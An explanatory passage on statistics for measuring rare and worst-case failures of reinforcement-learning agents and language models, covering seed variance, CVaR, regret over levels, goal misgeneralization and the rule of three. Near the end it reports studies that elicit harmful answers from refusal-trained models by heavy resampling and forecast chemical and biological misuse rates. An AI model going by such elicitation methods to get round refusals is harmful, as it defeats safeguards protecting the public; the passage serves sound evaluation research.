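Statistics that include the tail take many runs to estimate reliably. Jordan and colleagues ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 classic environments to approximate the true distributions, then tested how well smaller samples matched them. They concluded that researchers shouldn't rely on the usual confidence intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals for the IQM worked well with ten. The studies used different tasks, and Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. But part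 of the gap probably comes from the IQM's trimming, which removes the rare results that a small sample is most likely to misrepresent.

### Can the user throw away a bad run?

The two camps are mostly answering different questions. A researcher with five runs per game who wants to know whether a new learning rule usually beats an old one needs a measure of typical performance, and the IQM is a fairly stable one. Someone about to train an agent once and rely on the result needs to know how badly that run might go.

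In practice, these cases differ in whether the user can discard a failed run. A company might train twenty agents in simulation, test them all and deploy the best. If two of them fail, it loses only computing time, provided its tests reveal the failures. The tail that matters to the company is therefore the one across episodes of the deployed agent. A robot that learns on the job has a single training run, so its owner needs to know about the lower tail across runs.

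Agarwal and colleagues don't suggest reporting the IQM alone. They also recommend a performance profile, a curve that shows the fraction of runs scoring above each threshold $\tau$. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, its height is

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

A reader can take any percentile from this curve, including the low ones that the IQM leaves out. For the version of agent A with one bad seed in a hundred, the curve is at 0.99 for every threshold from −500 up to just below 100, so the failures are visible. On a suite of tasks, though, the curve doesn't show whether a low score came from a failed seed or a hard game. A separate profile for each task would show that, but with five runs per task it would be very coarse.

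Another of their measures, the optimality gap, is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, such as human-level play. It includes the low scores but gives no credit for exceeding the target. Algorithms ranked differently on Atari under the optimality gap than under the IQM. Recent algorithms typically made gains on average, but seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level.

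### When the tail is a single seed

With ten seeds, a large number by the field's standards, the worst 10% is a single seed, so the 10% CVaR is the observed minimum.

Suppose that 5% of an algorithm's training runs return −500 and the rest return 100. (DQN fails about this often on PuddleWorld.) The true 10% CVaR is −200, since half of the worst 10% of runs are failures. An evaluator with ten seeds will get an estimate of 100 about 60% of the time and −500 about 40% of the time, but never anything close to −200. Two evaluators who test the same algorithm will reach opposite conclusions almost half the time. Using 100 seeds helps, but the estimate still ranges from about −380 to −20 in nine tests out of ten.

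Error bars computed with the bootstrap, the usual method, don't account for failures missing from the sampled runs. The bootstrap redraws seeds at random from the ones the evaluator already has and records how much the statistic varies. If all ten runs scored 100, every redraw gives 100 and the interval has zero width. The evaluator would then report a 10% CVaR of exactly 100, with no apparent uncertainty, for an algorithm that fails in one run out of twenty.

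*CRAX* (2026) presents a simulator for testing agents under safety constraints that is fast enough to train every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval for the final score shrank from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

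The tail across episodes is much easier to estimate than the tail across training runs. The worst 5% of 1,000 episodes from one policy is 50 episodes, which is enough for a usable average unless a few extremely bad returns dominate it. But those episodes describe only that policy, so 1,000 episodes from each of ten seeds still cover only ten training runs.

With few seeds, showing every run is more informative than calculating a CVaR. Patterson and colleagues also suggest tolerance intervals, which contain a stated share of all possible runs with a stated confidence. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, a tolerance interval doesn't shrink to zero width as runs are added, because performance varies between agents. It also shows when there is too little data. An evaluator needs 29 runs to be 95% confident that at least one came from the worst tenth of possible runs, and with ten runs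 the confidence is only 65%.

### The lower confidence bound

Another approach combines the mean and the spread in one number. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine a robot that cooks breakfast. One policy makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while another makes a slightly worse breakfast every day. Both have the same mean return, but most people would probably choose the consistent cook. To let users express that preference, the paper proposes the lower confidence bound:

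$$\mathrm{LCB} = \text{mean return} - \lambda \times \text{spread}$$

The user chooses λ, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary mean. The name comes from a method for optimizing uncertain functions and is slightly misleading here, because the formula penalizes variation between episodes, not uncertainty about the mean. The paper measures spread with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the returns from their median.

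The bound can reverse a ranking based on mean return. On a simulated four-legged robot with a randomly varied starting position, SAC had a mean return of 7,269, while a method that explicitly optimizes for consistency had 5,156. On the bound with λ = 2,000, SAC scored 3,646 and the other method scored 4,865.

That is an extreme value of λ, though. SAC's spread was only 1.7 points on a return of more than 7,000, so a user would prefer the steadier method only if they were willing to give up roughly 1,300 points of mean return to reduce the spread by one point. The case for the steadier method is stronger when the robot's actions are noisy, because SAC's spread was then 119 and a λ of about 17 would reverse the ranking.

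A more basic problem is that the bound can miss the failures that motivated it. Flageat and colleagues chose the median absolute deviation because outliers barely affect it, but the burned eggs are outliers. Suppose a superb breakfast returns 100, burned eggs return 0, and the consistent cook always returns 85. If the erratic cook makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, both cooks average 85 with a median absolute deviation of zero, so both score 85 whatever λ is. The IQR, which the paper offers as an alternative, would also be zero for both. The standard deviation would separate them, at about 36 for the erratic cook and 0 for the consistent one, and so would the 5% CVaR, at 0 and 85.

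### Tenth percentiles in offline learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as the logs of a turbine, and can't try anything out on the real system. This makes it hard to know when to stop training, because nobody can check whether the latest policy is good. In *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022) score algorithms as if training had stopped at a random late point. They test the policy regularly on a simulated industrial plant, averaging ten rollouts each time, and keep the last 10% of these scores from each run. They then pool the scores from five seeds and report the tenth percentile. They argue that a mean would hide the risk of deploying a policy much worse than average.

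In their results, this figure varied sharply across six datasets collected with a mediocre controller for one method, WSBC. It was the best of the nine methods on five of the datasets, scoring between −63 and −71, but on the sixth it scored −243 and came second to last. One bad seed might be enough to cause this, because each of the five seeds supplies a fifth of the pooled scores. The tenth percentile alone can't show whether one seed failed or all five did. If one seed in twenty had failed, its scores would make up only 5% of the pool and the tenth percentile would probably miss them. Averaging ten rollouts also dilutes any single disastrous episode, so the score mainly reflects bad seeds and bad stopping points.

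### Who reports a tail

Nobody seems to have counted how many current papers report a tail statistic. The closest evidence is a survey by Jordan and colleagues, which found that 91% of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022 compared algorithms on benchmarks. The survey gives no figure for how many reported a tail statistic.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding worst-case and CVaR figures for safety-critical tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the minimum over seeds, the mean of the worst 20% of runs, and the share of runs that score at least 0.9.

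The most detailed recent use comes from computer security. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to defend simulated networks and adopted several of Chan and colleagues' scores. They trained 25 times for each setup, tested each final policy for 1,000 episodes, and calculated a 5% CVaR. They say earlier work on such agents reported only the mean reward and its variance.

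One study tested whether simple rewards train better network defenders than the elaborate ones standard in the field. The score was the number of compromised machines, so lower is better. In an abstract simulator with networks of up to 50 machines, agents trained with the best simple reward did better both on average and in the tail. They averaged 2.00 compromised machines overall and 2.16 in their worst 5% of episodes, compared with 6.21 and 6.52 for agents trained with the elaborate reward.

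In a more realistic simulation of a 13-machine company network, the simple reward with the best mean led to fewer compromised machines on average than the simulator's standard reward (1.29 against 1.41), but more in the worst 5% of episodes (3.11 against 2.02). Attackers also disrupted the network's most important server more often under the simple reward, 0.28 times per episode against 0.03. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards of this kind produce lower-risk policies, which fits the results from the first simulator much better than those from the second.

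## Scoring an agent on the environments where it does worst

An agent may train reliably and behave consistently on most levels, yet fail every time on one kind of level. A test that leaves out that kind will miss the failures. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), who work on robots that navigate warehouses, note that learned policies are often tested on only a few of their training environments. A deliberate search or a much larger sample of levels can find the levels where the agent fails.

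### Searching for the worst maze

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. A program generated the mazes, and on average the agents were as good as people at finding the goal. The researchers then optimized the mazes' structure to make the agents do badly. DeepMind's summary of the work (2019) reports that the agents completely failed to find the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes. Someone designing a hard test by hand would probably have drawn large, winding mazes and never tried such simple ones.

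The failures also carried over from one agent to another, even between agents with very different network architectures. The cause is therefore probably something the agents had in common, such as gaps in the mazes they trained on, rather than a quirk of one training run. This means a maze where one agent fails is a useful test for other agents, and a second agent may be a poor backup for the first.

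In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Everett, Cobb and colleagues ran a related search. They first trained a neural network on environments from a handwritten generator, so that it could compress each one into a short code and rebuild it from that code. An optimizer then proposed codes, the network turned them into environments, the agents played in them, and the optimizer used the scores to choose the next codes. Searching over codes is much easier than altering an environment one pixel at a time.

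In a racing game, the search found a track with many sharp, unexpected corners where the agent consistently crashed and scored 0.13. The agent scored 0.99 on its best track, which was roughly a rectangle. In a game where four agents harvest resources, the average reward was 0.61, and the search found a layout that reduced it to 0.05.

A low score alone doesn't show whether the agent is bad or the environment is. The harvesting result is weaker evidence against the agents than it appears, because resources in this game grow back faster when other resources are nearby, and the search had spread them out so that they lost this bonus. Any agents would harvest less in such a world. The crashes seem more attributable to the agent. When Everett and colleagues trained new agents only on crash-prone tracks, the crash rate fell from 11% to 4%, so at least some of the crashes were avoidable. The new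 agents earned 5% less reward because they drove more slowly.

### The worst 1% of 10,000 levels

Sampling levels from a stated distribution gives up some of a search's reach in exchange for known frequencies.

Researchers who train agents on large numbers of generated levels have usually tested them on a few levels designed by hand. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, object that such levels are arbitrary and don't test whether an agent can cope with the worst solvable levels. They propose a CVaR over levels instead:

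1. Sample 10,000 random levels on which it is possible to reach the goal.
2. Run the trained agent for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Select the α% of levels where it succeeded least often.
4. Run the agent again on those levels, and report its average success rate in the new episodes.

They do this for every seed and report the mean and standard error across seeds. The result measures performance on the worst levels, averaged across training runs. Performance is also averaged within each level, so an agent that fails 1% of the time on every level scores 99% whatever α is.

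Step 4 is needed because the agent does badly on some of the selected levels only by chance. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every level, so its true success rate on the worst 1% of levels is also 90%. With 10 episodes per level, about 16 of the 10,000 levels will show five or fewer successes by chance, and about 112 will show exactly six. The agent's measured success rate on the worst 100 levels will average only 58%, although they are no harder than the rest. When the agent runs on them again, its success rate will return to about 90%.

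The rerun can err in the other direction and give too high a score, because some of the selected levels may not be among the worst. Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time on 100 hard levels and 90% of the time on the other 9,900. The worst 100 levels in step 3 will include only about 66 of the hard ones, along with 34 ordinary levels where the agent was unlucky. The agent's average success rate on the selected levels is 46% in the original episodes and 64% in the rerun, while its true rate on the 100 hard levels is 50%.

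The two averages bracket the truth in general, at least in expectation:

$$\text{original average} \;\le\; \text{true average on the worst } \alpha\% \;\le\; \text{rerun average}$$

The original average is pulled down because levels are selected partly for bad luck. The rerun average can't, in expectation, be below the true average for the hardest 100 levels, because no other group of 100 has a lower true average. An evaluator could report both averages, since the episodes have already been run.

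More episodes per level would narrow the gap. Running 100 on every level would separate the hard levels from the ordinary ones almost perfectly, but it would take a million episodes. It would take fewer episodes to run 90 more on just the worst 1,000 levels, which should contain about 95 of the 100 hard ones, and use the new results to choose the worst 100. A final run on the chosen levels would then give about 52%.

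### Nearly tied on average, apart in the tail

Rutherford and colleagues used their protocol to compare ways of choosing training levels. One of their test environments was JaxNav, where a simulated robot half a meter wide has to use laser range readings to cross a cluttered map 11 meters square. The simplest method, domain randomization, trains on random levels, while the others try to pick levels that will teach the agent more.

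The methods had similar success rates over all 10,000 levels, and each solved the great majority. On the worst levels, the paper's own method, Sampling for Learnability, had the highest success rate over a wide range of α. In Minigrid, a simpler maze environment, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed levels, but Sampling for Learnability did significantly better on the worst sampled ones.

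Each agent is scored on its own worst levels, so two agents' scores may come from entirely different mazes. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compared methods level by level, counting how many levels each method solved more often than its rival. Sampling for Learnability generally did better by this measure too.

The gap between methods on their worst levels depends on the level generator. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls, the methods performed very similarly on Minigrid, even on these levels. On JaxNav, Sampling for Learnability still performed significantly better, perhaps because steering the robot is difficult even on a fairly empty map.

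The agent may also do much worse on some possible levels than on any of the sampled ones. A kind of maze that the generator produces once in 100,000 levels has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 10,000, so searches like the one Ruderman and colleagues carried out are still useful.

### Levels that no agent can solve

Without its restriction to solvable levels, the protocol couldn't compare agents by their worst levels. If walls enclose the goal in even one level, every agent scores zero there, so every agent's minimum over levels is zero. The tail average has the same problem. If 2% of levels are unsolvable, every agent's worst 1% averages zero.

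Removing the impossible levels isn't always enough, because some solvable levels offer much less reward than others. The usual repair is to score the agent by its regret, its shortfall from the best achievable return. For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi', \theta] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi, \theta]$$

On an unsolvable level both terms are the same, so the regret is zero and the level has no effect on the worst case. A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret is as small as possible:

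$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \theta)$$

A made-up comparison of two agents, D and E, shows how much the choice of statistic matters:

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent D | Agent E | D's regret | E's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 100 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Winding maze | 60 | 25 | 45 | 35 | 15 |
| Long corridor | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

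If the levels are equally common, D has the better mean, 33.75 against 31.25. The agents tie on the minimum over all four levels. Excluding the level with the sealed goal, D has the better minimum, 10 against 5, but only because of a corridor where there is little to gain or lose. E has the smaller maximum regret, 25 against 35, because D earns less than half of what it could have in the winding maze.

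Regret measures how far an agent's return falls short of the best possible return, so a bad outcome can have low regret. If fog makes a crash unavoidable in some environment, an autopilot that crashes there has zero regret. An engineer trying to improve the autopilot can reasonably ignore that environment, but an operator deciding whether to fly in fog needs to know the raw return.

### Why regret is hard to compute

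Calculating regret requires the best achievable return on each level, and finding that return usually means solving the level. If there were a reliable way to solve the levels, there might be little need for a learned agent.

In some simple cases, the best return is known. An ordinary path-finding algorithm can compute it for a small maze. If success and failure are the only outcomes, and a perfect policy would always succeed, then an agent with success rate $p$ has a regret of $1 - p$. On such levels, the protocol of Rutherford and colleagues already measures regret, since the levels with the least success also have the most regret.

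In harder cases, researchers use approximations. They developed these for unsupervised environment design, a family of training methods in which an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent seems to have high regret. One popular approximation, MaxMC, replaces the best achievable return with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the agent has ever obtained on the level. It then subtracts $\hat V(o_t)$, the agent's own prediction of its return from what it observes at step $t$, and averages over the $T$ steps of the episode:

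$$\mathrm{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max} - \hat V(o_t)\big)$$

Both substitutions can cause large errors in estimated regret. Suppose success returns 1 and failure returns 0. On a solvable level where the agent has always failed, $R_{\max}$ is 0. If the agent also predicts a return of 0, its estimated regret is 0, but its true regret is 1. On a level where the agent always succeeds, $R_{\max}$ is 1. If it predicts a return of only 0.6, its estimated regret is 0.4, but its true regret is 0. An adversary using these estimates would choose the level the agent always solves over the one it always fails.

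Rutherford and colleagues checked for this on JaxNav. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent almost never solved to those it almost always solved, and compared its success rate on each with the estimated regret. MaxMC had a slight positive correlation with success, whereas true regret falls as success rises. Another common approximation, positive value loss, was so noisy that it also prioritized levels the agent had already solved. The researchers suspect that the agent's predictions cause these problems, because a robot that sees only part of the map can't judge its prospects well. The agent could already solve most of the levels that these methods had stored for further training.

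Sampling for Learnability scores levels by $p(1-p)$ rather than by an estimate of regret, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the level. It runs the agent on random levels and trains it on those with the highest scores. The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails, so unsolvable levels score zero without anyone having to identify them.

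Regret itself also worked well when the researchers could calculate it. They trained an agent on solvable JaxNav levels chosen by $1 - p$, and it matched Sampling for Learnability on the worst levels. The agent performed poorly when they used the same formula without excluding unsolvable levels. The formula gives an unsolvable level the highest possible score of 1, although its true regret is 0, so training concentrated on levels the agent couldn't learn from.

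### Training for the mean or for the worst regret

Agents can also fail on rare levels because they have learned the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. For example, a mouse in a maze might get a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. An agent that learns to run to the corner will do almost perfectly in training, but in deployment it will still run skillfully to the corner when the cheese is somewhere else. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked whether training for minimax regret would prevent this.

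Their theory separates the true goal (the cheese) from a proxy goal (the corner). On a distinguishing level, a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still lose more than an amount $C$ of the true return. On all other levels, any policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. The theory also allows for imperfect training, which stops at a policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score.

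The paper's theorem about training for the mean assumes that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training levels are distinguishing, some policy satisfies the training process but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. If a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, that policy's true return in deployment is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of mean return. A training process with a tolerance of 0.01 could stop at that policy, even if the cheese will be away from the corner in every deployment maze. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy, only that it could.

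Training for minimax regret rules out the mouse that always runs to the corner, because it loses nearly all the reward it could have earned in some mazes, however rare those mazes are. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle do the best possible thing on each one, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of those levels, including the one it meets in deployment.

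Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In one world the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse has to collect keys to open chests. Training levels there mostly have few keys and many chests, so an agent may learn to hoard keys, which is wasteful when keys are plentiful and chests are scarce.

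Domain randomization, which trains for average performance, needed about 10% of training levels to be distinguishing to learn the right goal in the corner and chest worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer, and all of them succeeded at 1% in the corner world. The best combination was ACCEL, an adversary that makes random edits to levels, given the exact best return for each level. It performed well in every world even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

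The researchers could supply exact returns because a graph algorithm can solve these small worlds. When ACCEL instead estimated the best return from the highest one seen so far, it did worse than domain randomization in the chest world. An agent rarely earns a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the adversary underestimated the regret on the levels that mattered.

The adversary also has to be able to find or create distinguishing levels. A method that only replays sampled levels can't use a kind of level that never appears in the sample. ACCEL, which also edits levels, could prevent misgeneralization even when the original training distribution had no distinguishing levels, but only if its edits could create them.

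To see which levels cause trained agents to fail, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fixed the walls and the mouse's starting point, moved the cheese to each of 122 positions, and colored a map of the maze by the agent's average return. Agents trained with the better methods succeeded at more positions. An evaluator who can vary one feature of a level at a time could make a similar map, which would show a pattern in the failures that a single tail average would not show.

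The guarantee for minimax regret has conditions that may be hard to meet outside a grid world. It weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two mazes look identical at the start, but the goal is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and there is time to open only one door. A policy that knew the maze would always succeed, so an agent that can't tell the mazes apart has a regret of at least one half in one of them. The paper gives a modified guarantee that allows for this unavoidable regret.

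The reward must also be correct on the rare levels where the true goal and the proxy call for different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these cases. If the designer had rewarded reaching the corner because the cheese had always been there, the adversary would find no regret in an agent that went to the corner and ignored the cheese.

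## How many trials it takes to bound a rare failure

An average over episodes or levels reflects only failures that occurred during the test. If a failure is rare enough, a test of ordinary size will probably not include it, and the evaluator has to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

Suppose each episode fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ episodes contain no failure is

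$$(1-p)^n$$

For agent A, with its 1% failure rate, this is the 37% given earlier for 100 episodes, and 5% for 300.

An evaluator with $n$ clean episodes can turn this around and ask which failure probability would make such a record a 5% fluke. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes $n$ independent test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability $p$ is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At this confidence level, 300 episodes without a failure support the claim that $p$ is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$. If the test did contain failures, the 95% bound is about $4.7/n$ after one failure, $6.3/n$ after two and $10.5/n$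 after five.

The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate above $3/n$ would complete $n$ trials without failing less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below $3/n$ also depends on what the evaluator had reason to expect before the test.

A zero-failure requirement can also rule out good agents. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% target, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 episodes.

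The formula assumes independent trials, but an agent's trials often aren't independent. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of levels, and an evaluator runs 10 episodes on each of 30 levels. The 300 episodes give only 30 independent chances to find a bad level, so the evaluator will see no failures 74% of the time, rather than the 5% expected from 300 independent trials. If failures depend on the level or seed, $n$ has to count levels or seeds instead of episodes.

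An agent can have a nonzero failure rate even if a test finds no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation of an OpenAI model that found no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930, at 95% confidence.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a small test can miss. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. They first had each model give one response per request, always choosing the most likely next word, and Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the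 figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the automated judge that scored the responses. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, at least on that model's responses.

### Bounding a rate and estimating it

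A bound may be all that an evaluator needs to approve an agent, but comparing two agents or predicting the number of accidents requires an estimate of $p$. The standard error of a measured failure rate, relative to the rate itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

A test of $n$ trials with failure probability $p$ produces $np$ failures on average, and the precision of the estimated failure rate depends on that number. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about $100/p$ trials.

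| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to bound it at 95% confidence | Trials needed to estimate it within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |

Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand rollouts of either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contained no failures, which shows only that each model's failure rate is probably below 0.15%. It took a few hundred thousand rollouts to confirm that fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

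### What a tail statistic costs

The mean is usually the cheapest statistic to estimate. Hong, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give the large-sample variances of the usual estimates of a quantile and of CVaR at level α. They write the formulas for financial losses. For returns, where low values are the bad ones, the formulas become:

| Statistic | Variance of the estimate | Episodes relative to the mean, α = 5% | Episodes relative to the mean, α = 1% |
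|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\sigma^2 / n$ | 1 | 1 |
| Quantile | $\alpha(1-\alpha) / \big(n f(q_\alpha)^2\big)$ | 4.5 | 14 |
| CVaR | $\mathrm{Var}\big[(q_\alpha - G)^+\big] / (n\alpha^2)$ | 6.1 | 21 |

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns, $f(q_\alpha)$ is their density at the quantile, and $(q_\alpha - G)^+$ is how far a return $G$ falls below the quantile, or zero if it doesn't. The last two columns apply the formulas to normally distributed returns and show how many times more episodes it takes to estimate each statistic as precisely as the mean.

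A quantile is hard to estimate where returns are sparse, because only a few episodes separate widely different estimates. A CVaR estimate averages only about $n\alpha$ episodes, and its accuracy also depends on how widely their returns vary. If the worst returns are extremely spread out, estimating CVaR can take far more episodes than the table lists.

Agent A is such a case. (The quantile formula doesn't apply to it, because its returns take only two values.) If the measured failure rate $\hat p$ is at most 5%, the estimated mean is $100 - 600\hat p$ and the estimated 5% CVaR is $100 - 600\hat p/0.05$. An error in $\hat p$ therefore affects the CVaR estimate 20 times as much as the mean estimate, so estimating the CVaR as precisely as the mean takes 400 times as many episodes.

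The CVaR still takes fewer episodes than the mean to tell A from agent B, which always returns 90. The agents' means differ by only 4 points, while their CVaRs differ by 110. An evaluator needs about 890 episodes for the gap in means to be twice its standard error, and about 470 for the gap in CVaRs.

### A minimum that can be compared

An agent's lowest observed return falls as trials are added, so an evaluator can't compare minimums from tests of different sizes. If an agent's returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, its lowest return will average about 85 in tests of 10 episodes, 75 in tests of 100, 68 in tests of 1,000 and 61 in tests of 10,000.

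The rule of three gives a statement that is comparable. If more than a fraction $p$ of all episodes returned less than the observed minimum $m_n$, then all $n$ test episodes would have had to miss that worst fraction, which happens with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. So with 95% confidence,

$$P(G < m_n) \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the lowest return in 1,000 episodes is 40, the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of episodes return less than 40. This holds for any distribution of returns, provided the episodes are independent and drawn from the distribution the evaluator cares about.

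With 300 episodes, the lowest return is a 95% confidence lower bound on the 1% quantile, the value that at most 1% of episodes fall below. With 3,000 episodes, the 21st lowest return is also a 95% confidence lower bound on that quantile. For the same agent, the 21st lowest of 3,000 will usually be higher than the lowest of 300, so the larger study usually gives a tighter bound.

Like any quantile, the bound limits how often an episode will be worse than the minimum, but not how much worse it could be.

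### Extending the tail beyond the data

The formula for a clean record also applies to the worst of many inputs. Angell and colleagues define a request's risk as the probability that the model responds to it harmfully. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ requests exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. If one request in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, a sample of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of including such a request, and a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance.

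They estimated $F$ from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, and the estimate predicted the worst risk among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, since the second group was little more than twice as large and contained other wordings of the same requests. The method also fails above the highest risk in the test data, because no test request exceeds that level. The estimate of $F$ there is 1, so the formula gives a probability of zero for any number of requests.

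Going further requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate thousand-year floods from much shorter records, helps to choose one. A well-known theorem holds that the average of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of what the quantities are. A similar theorem covers the largest of many independent quantities. If its distribution settles into a stable shape after suitable rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families:

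- Weibull, for quantities with a hard upper limit that the record approaches.
- Gumbel, for tails that thin out quickly. In the simplest case, an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in the number of draws raises the record by the same amount.
- Fréchet, for heavy tails, where each tenfold increase multiplies the record by roughly the same factor.

For an exponential tail, the extrapolation is a straight line on a log-probability scale. If one case in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3, then one in 100,000 should score above 5. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) presents the limit theorems of extreme value theory as a natural source for the assumptions that extrapolation needs. It also notes that the resulting models are hard to evaluate. Checking the forecast would take enough data to estimate the failure rate without it.

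### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the straight-line method to language models. A single response either shows a bad behavior or doesn't, so a test without failures seems to contain no information about how close the model came. They therefore measure each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior, which can be tiny without being zero. They then convert it to a score:

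$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and spreads out very small probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is a linear function of that score. By definition, the share above $Q(n)$ is $1/n$, so

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

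where $a$ is negative. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose one query in 100 scores above −2, a failure probability of 0.06%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, a failure probability of 1.1%. The score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 100,000 should score around −0.5, a failure probability of 19%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no failures.

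Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

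The straight-line method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4, a factor of about 250. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the straight-line method's average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

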